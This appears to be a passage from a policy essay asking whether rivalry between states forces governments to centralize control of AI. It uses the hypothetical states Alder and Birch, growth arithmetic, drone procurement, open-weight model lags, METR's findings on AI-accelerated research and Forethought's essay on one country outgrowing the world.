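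Police cameras that help a government control its own people make it more dangerous to its neighbors only if they free soldiers or money for use abroad. The gain in innovation could matter more. But police contracts in places without recent unrest also led companies to develop commercial software, though the effect may have been somewhat larger after unrest. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from government money and data, which an elected government can also provide. The American military, for example, paid for much of the early internet. A country whose courts keep people's faces out of police databases would probably lose some ground in facial recognition, but that is only one part of AI, and the loss might be acceptable.

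### Military command and procurement

AI can analyze reports from satellites, ships and aircraft faster than officers can, so a general may be able to direct units once left to their own commanders. Hendrycks and colleagues think armies will have to adopt AI for this analysis, but warn that people approving its recommendations at high speed may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept." They would keep human approval for the most serious and escalatory attacks rather than for every engagement. They also describe drones as cheap, lethal and decentralized, and AI can make drones less dependent on central command. If an enemy jams the radio link to headquarters, a drone that can find its own target is more useful than one that waits for instructions.

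Ukraine has decentralized some of its drone purchasing while fighting for its survival. Since 2025 its units have been able to order drones through Brave1 Market, a government website. They earn points by submitting video of confirmed hits and spend them on the models they want. Soldiers at the front know which drones still work against current Russian jamming, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind. The government still finances the system, checks the videos and decides how many points each kind of target is worth. We don't know how the same units would have done with drones chosen by a ministry, and people still steer many of the drones by hand. But the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a desperate war always centralizes decisions.

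Dispersed purchasing is also different from dispersed political power. Ukraine has held no national elections under martial law, so a sergeant gained a choice of drones while citizens could not vote out the government. Conversely, the United States and Britain gave supreme commanders enormous authority in the Second World War but kept their legislatures, and elected leaders could still dismiss the commanders.

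Automation could weaken that kind of control by removing people who might refuse an illegal order. Developers can also refuse, but in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to limit their ability to do so. It wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

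If OpenAI described its agreement correctly, the Pentagon accepted similar limits from one supplier while punishing another for them. Rivalry with China therefore probably did not force the government to remove the limits, and the dispute may have been more about who had the right to set them. Removing them would have moved a decision from a private company to an elected government that Congress and the courts can restrain, as long as they are willing to, so it would not simply have concentrated power. The dispute does show that one company's refusal can achieve little when the government has other suppliers.

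### Computing power

The case that centralization gives an advantage is easiest to make for chips. According to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of its top machine learning researchers. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. If four companies with equal resources each train their own model, a government that merged them could train one model on four times as many chips as any of them has alone.

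But the merged project would have one set of managers deciding what to try, and no competitor to prove them wrong if they backed the wrong method. Merging also does much less for a country that already has good models and wants to use them. A million chips can do about the same amount of everyday work whether one owner has all of them or a hundred owners have ten thousand each. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a nation's power may depend on its supply of chips, but they are describing the national total, which doesn't depend on a single owner.

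China could probably merge its AI projects more easily than America could, but it hasn't. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports no concerted effort in Beijing to centralize computing power. So neither leading country has yet adopted the centralization that competition supposedly requires. This could change quickly, because a government would have far fewer data centers to seize than farms or workshops.

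Models that anyone can download have made dispersed use of AI practical, though dispersed training of the most capable models mostly isn't. The downloadable models are not far behind the best. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) covers a model that, by Xiaomi's account, scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leader that month. Users can run and modify the model without Xiaomi's permission, but they still depend on Xiaomi, or another large company with a great many chips, to train the next one.

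### If the race is partly a sales pitch

The case for compulsion depends on the danger from rivals being real, but some of the people who warn of it benefit from being believed. Transformer's article traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017. That year Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the "AI War". His company had won a large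 Pentagon contract three years earlier.

Transformer argues that China's plans don't fit this account. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Its five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic, which the article also describes as promoting the race.

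Someone with a stake in an argument can still be right about it. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and a government can have ambitions that it leaves out of its published plans. China could also become a stronger rival without trying to build superintelligence, if it spread AI through its factories faster than anyone else. The article's evidence therefore weakens the claim that America must rush toward one decisive system more than it weakens the claim that America has to use AI.

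American officials have also responded to the same race with opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to keep China behind. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, and Nvidia, which sells them, called the controls misguided. People who agree that there is a race disagree about whether to sell the other side its most important supplies, so competition almost certainly left the government a choice.

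Leaders who overestimate a threat can make it real. In the stag hunt between Alder and Birch, each state held back only if it was at least 80 percent sure that the other would too. Suppose Birch is 85 percent sure until its arms makers persuade it to lower that estimate to 75. Birch then arms, although Alder has done nothing. Alder sees new foundries across the border and arms as well, which seems to prove the arms makers right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind Transformer's article, fears that the story of an AI race will become self-fulfilling in this way.

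A mistake about centralization could last longer than a mistake about a rival's weapons. Suppose U.S. officials wrongly believed that China was succeeding because its government controlled AI, and took over the American AI industry in response. Inspectors can correct an overestimate of a rival's missiles by counting them, but nobody could easily show what American companies would have achieved if they had stayed independent. If the takeover slowed American progress, officials might blame too little control. Rivals now rarely conquer badly organized countries, so the United States could survive the error for decades, and other governments might copy it.

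## How large an AI advantage would have to be

A badly organized country can survive for decades if its rivals pull ahead slowly, or if falling behind puts it in little danger. Simple arithmetic shows how slowly the gap would have to grow and how small the danger would have to be. The figures for Alder and Birch are again an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose the two states start with equally large economies and both use AI. Alder puts it under central control, while Birch leaves it with many companies, towns and agencies. If central control adds *s* to Alder's yearly growth, compounded continuously, then after *T* years Alder's economy is larger than Birch's by a factor of

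*eˢᵀ*.

Alder is three times as large once *sT* reaches the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. That takes 110 years if *s* is 1 percent, 22 years if it is 5 percent and 5.5 years if it is 20 percent.

Even 1 percent a year would be a lot for a form of government to add to growth. Income per head in the most advanced countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, according to *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. But a small difference in growth can produce a large gap over centuries. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts Britain's income per head at about five times Mali's in 1800 and 25 times Mali's today, which implies an *s* of about 0.7 percent.

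Some forecasts for AI are far higher. Coefficient Giving's report defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. If Alder grew by 30 percent a year and Birch, without AI, by 2 percent, Alder would be three times as large in about four and a half years. But if Birch used AI under dispersed control and grew by 27 percent, Alder would need 47 years to reach the same lead. A forecast of explosive growth is therefore a strong reason to adopt AI, but very weak evidence about who has to control it.

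### Waiting to see

Birch can safely delay centralizing if the gap with Alder widens slowly compared with the time Birch needs to change. Suppose its assembly waits until Alder is 10 percent ahead before it starts to centralize, and the change takes five years, during which the gap keeps widening. By the end, Alder's economy is 16 percent larger than Birch's if *s* is 1 percent, 41 percent larger if *s* is 5 percent, and three times as large if *s* is 20 percent.

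Waiting also lets Birch see whether central control works in Alder before adopting it, perhaps irreversibly. Officials who gain control of AI have reasons to keep it, so centralizing by mistake could be harder to undo than waiting too long.

Alder may take away the option by refusing to sell Birch any more of the chips it needs, or by attacking as soon as the change begins, as Poland's neighbors did.

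### What falling behind costs in a war

A smaller economy threatens Birch's independence only if Alder can turn its lead into military strength and might use it. If Alder is *R* times as strong, the contest formula used earlier gives Birch a chance of winning of

*1 / (1 + Rᵐ)*,

where *m* again measures how decisive the contest is. If *R* is 1.5, Birch wins 40 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and about 16.5 percent of the time when *m* is 4. Two equal states would each win half the time, so falling behind raises Birch's chance of losing a war by 10 points in the first case and 33.5 points in the second.

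Suppose the chance of war is 2 percent a year. The chance of at least one war in twenty years is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Multiplying this by the added risk of losing gives the expected harm from refusing central control. This is about 3 percent of the harm from defeat if *m* is 1, and about 11 percent if *m* is 4.

Birch has to weigh this cost against the value it places on keeping power dispersed. If defeat would be as bad as losing ten years' output, the expected cost equals about 1.7 percent of output a year for twenty years in the first case and 5.6 percent in the second. If Birch's people would give up at most 3 percent of their income to keep their assembly's powers, they would keep those powers in the first case and centralize in the second.

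These figures assume that Alder is 1.5 times as strong from the first day, so they are too high if the gap opens gradually. If *s* is 2 percent and military strength is proportional to output, Alder would take twenty years to reach that lead, and the expected cost would be about half as large.

The figures are much too low if a state's weakness makes an attack on it more likely. Suppose *m* is 4 and Alder's lead makes war three times as likely, at 6 percent a year. Birch's chance of losing a war within twenty years, counting only the first one, is then 59 percent, compared with 17 percent if it had kept up. The expected harm from declining to keep up rises from 11 to about 43 percent of the harm from defeat. A government in Birch's position should worry at least as much about whether Alder wants to attack as about the size of Alder's lead.

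Birch would also lose income by growing more slowly. But if its people accept a lower income because they want to keep shared rule, no rival has forced them to give it up.

### Nuclear weapons and allies

Nuclear weapons can make a lead in military strength nearly useless for conquest. If Birch could still destroy Alder's cities after Alder attacked, Alder would lose far more than it could gain, even if its army won every battle. Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a state with such a force does not need to match its rival's. This resembles an *m* close to zero in the formula, where the ratio of strength hardly affects the result.

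South Korea's economy is roughly sixty times the size of North Korea's, yet the North has kept its independence. Nuclear weapons are only part of the reason, since North Korea first tested one in 2006 and for decades before that relied on an alliance with China and on artillery that could shell Seoul. Still, the case shows that a country can survive next to a hostile neighbor with a far larger economy.

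Nuclear deterrence covers only some dangers, because a state can't credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons over every island dispute or cyberattack. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Better technology might also weaken deterrence. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy.

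If AI helped Alder locate all of Birch's missile submarines, a lead that Birch had safely ignored for years could quickly become dangerous. Birch might then have to adopt AI to hide its submarines or track Alder's. Adoption would be compulsory for that military use, but Birch could still leave AI in its hospitals, banks and factories under dispersed control.

Allies can make up for weakness too. If Alder is three times as strong as Birch, and two other states of Birch's size join Birch, the sides are equal. With an *m* of 4, Birch would win about 1 percent of the time alone and half the time with both allies. Even if the chance that the allies will come is only 50 percent, Birch's overall chance of winning is about 26 percent. Birch may also be able to use its allies' AI, as long as it trusts them not to cut off access.

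### How quickly others can copy the leader

The best current evidence on copying comes from *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. They show roughly what a country or company could still use if the leading developers refused to sell to it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the gap had reopened. The top closed model led the top open one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024.

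The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from a previous range of six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and argues that the lag is almost twice as long as public tests suggest. Epoch's four months would then be nearly eight.

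The faster the leader grows, the larger the gap a given lag produces. Suppose Birch's economy is always the size Alder's was four months earlier. If both grow by 2 percent a year, Alder's economy is less than 1 percent larger. At 30 percent a year it is 9 percent larger, and if output doubles every year it is 26 percent larger. If output doubled every month, Alder's economy would be sixteen times as large. A follower that copies as quickly as before can therefore still fall into danger if growth speeds up.

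A lag of four months suggests roughly how far behind a country would stay if it had to rely on open models, but it doesn't estimate what the country would gain by centralizing. Several competing private companies make the leading closed models, and developers of open models often have fewer chips. The index also measures performance on tests, which may not translate into growth or military strength.

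For some purposes, a model several months behind is good enough. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. The leader can prepare during the lag, which AISI describes as a window for defenders with access to the best closed systems. But once the follower has such a tool, its working attacks may be nearly as useful as those from a better model.

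### Progress behind closed doors

Open models may be further behind than these estimates suggest, because developers don't release everything they have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw test scores for three models stronger than any the public had seen.

A head start would be worth much more if AI sped up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published less than two months later, was more alarming. According to Rodriguez's summary, Anthropic was improving its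 models about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from the company's use of AI in its research.

If AI accounted for 80 percent of the added pace, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, nearly a doubling. The September finding and METR's best guess are therefore closer than they first appear. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in a November 10 filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on its expectations for future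 models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The findings also concern research at one company, and doubling the speed of a country's leading AI developer does not double the country's growth rate. Anthropic reached this pace as a private company with several close competitors, so its progress is not evidence that a government would have done better by taking control.

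Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that secrecy could lengthen leads. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company also tries to prevent large-scale *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 blocks customers with newer accounts from editing its earlier context, which Anthropic says makes distillation harder. Anthropic probably can't stop distillation entirely while it sells the model, because customers have to see the model's answers.

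### From better models to a stronger country

Even a large lead in research takes time to reach factories and armies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries can use, such as electricity, take decades to raise a whole country's productivity because firms have to reorganize their work and train people. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Twenty years later they supplied about half.

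Ding also argues that a country gains more by spreading such a technology widely than by dominating its invention. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, and the United States did not lead in much of science. But the United States trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, which Ding thinks helped it overtake Britain. If AI works the same way, a government may strengthen its country more by helping thousands of firms use ordinary models than by gathering the best researchers into one secret project.

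Slow diffusion makes Alder's lead grow more slowly, but it also means Birch needs longer to change if it decides to follow. Suppose slow diffusion reduces *s* from 20 to 5 percent and doubles Birch's changeover from five years to ten. If Birch starts when Alder is 10 percent ahead, Alder will be about 1.8 times as large as Birch when Birch finishes, instead of three times as large. In this example, Birch gains more from the slower growth of Alder's lead than it loses from the longer changeover.

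Ding's theory rests on a few historical transitions, and AI could spread faster than electricity did. A firm can start using AI on computers it already owns, whereas a factory had to replace shafts and belts to get the full benefit of electric motors. An army could put AI into drones or cyberattacks long before AI raised productivity across the economy. Slow diffusion is therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden economic gap than a sudden military one.

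### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The calculation so far has kept *s* constant, but an early lead could also make growth itself accelerate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research organization, starts from the idea that advanced AI would let a country use its output to create more labor. The added labor would produce more output, which the country could then use to create still more labor. The essay illustrates this with

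*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*,

where *Y₀* is a country's starting output and *k* measures how strongly its size speeds up its growth.

Suppose Alder starts with an output of 1 and Birch with 0.8, and *k* is 0.05. At first Alder grows by 5 percent a year and Birch by 4 percent. Alder's output is 1.25 times Birch's at the start, 1.5 times after ten years, 2 times after fifteen and 6 times after nineteen. The formula makes Alder's output infinite in the twentieth year, so it can't hold that long. The example still shows why a government might be wrong to judge the danger by the first ten years.

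The simple version ignores trade. Forethought points out that if the United States had a quarter of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent that, a country would need more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. Forethought considers this possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise might give the United States about 70 percent. The leader would also have to do without some of its suppliers. For instance, the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for machines that make advanced chips.

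The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, since most of the world's workers and factories are there. An American AI might teach a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Foreign engineers could also take American products apart, and spies could steal designs. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying.

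A government that controlled its companies could forbid profitable sales abroad, which would make its own country poorer but its rivals poorer still. In the growth formula, *s* would rise because others grew more slowly. This advantage of central control doesn't depend on making better AI. Birch might still do better by forming a trading bloc with the other excluded countries, stealing the technology, or building its own with foreign partners than by centralizing as well.

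A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks Forethought overestimates how much other countries would copy the leader, because once AI does all the research, no human employees will know the secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter argues that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else, provided the rest of the world doesn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo. Forethought also sets aside military intervention. But nuclear-armed rivals who expected to become irrelevant would have a strong reason to intervene early, probably with the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

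Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots that doubled every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It considers faster doubling more plausible if AI has improved itself further by then. Even so, the government would have strong reasons to intervene before a company became that powerful.

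### When Birch would have to centralize

The table shows the expected loss over twenty years from refusing central control, as a share of the loss from defeat. It assumes that Alder's lead stays the same and does not affect the chance of war.

| Alder's strength relative to Birch's | 2% yearly chance of war, *m* = 1 | 2% yearly chance of war, *m* = 4 | 0.2% yearly chance of war, *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
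| 1.1 times | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 times | 3.3% | 11.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 times | 8.3% | 16.2% | 1.9% |

Suppose Birch's people would give up 2 percent of output a year to keep power dispersed, and defeat would again be as bad as losing ten years' output. They would then accept an expected cost of up to 4 percent. Birch would have to centralize if Alder were three times as strong and the chance of war were 2 percent a year. If Alder were only 1.5 times as strong, at the same chance of war, Birch would have to centralize only if war were decisive. It could keep power dispersed in all the other cases, including when Alder is three times as strong but war is rare.

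An isolated state with no nuclear weapons is therefore the most likely to face compulsion, if central control gives a hostile neighbor a large lead before the state can follow. An *s* of 20 percent and a five-year changeover would be enough. A state that can copy within months is much safer, as long as output isn't doubling several times a year. A state with reliable allies or a secure nuclear force could tolerate a larger gap, unless AI gave its rival a way to disarm it or its own weakness made an attack more likely.

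The size of Alder's lead would depend on how much dispersed control slowed Birch down. Nobody has measured this effect, and if Ding is right about how countries benefit from such technologies, dispersed control could even speed Birch up.
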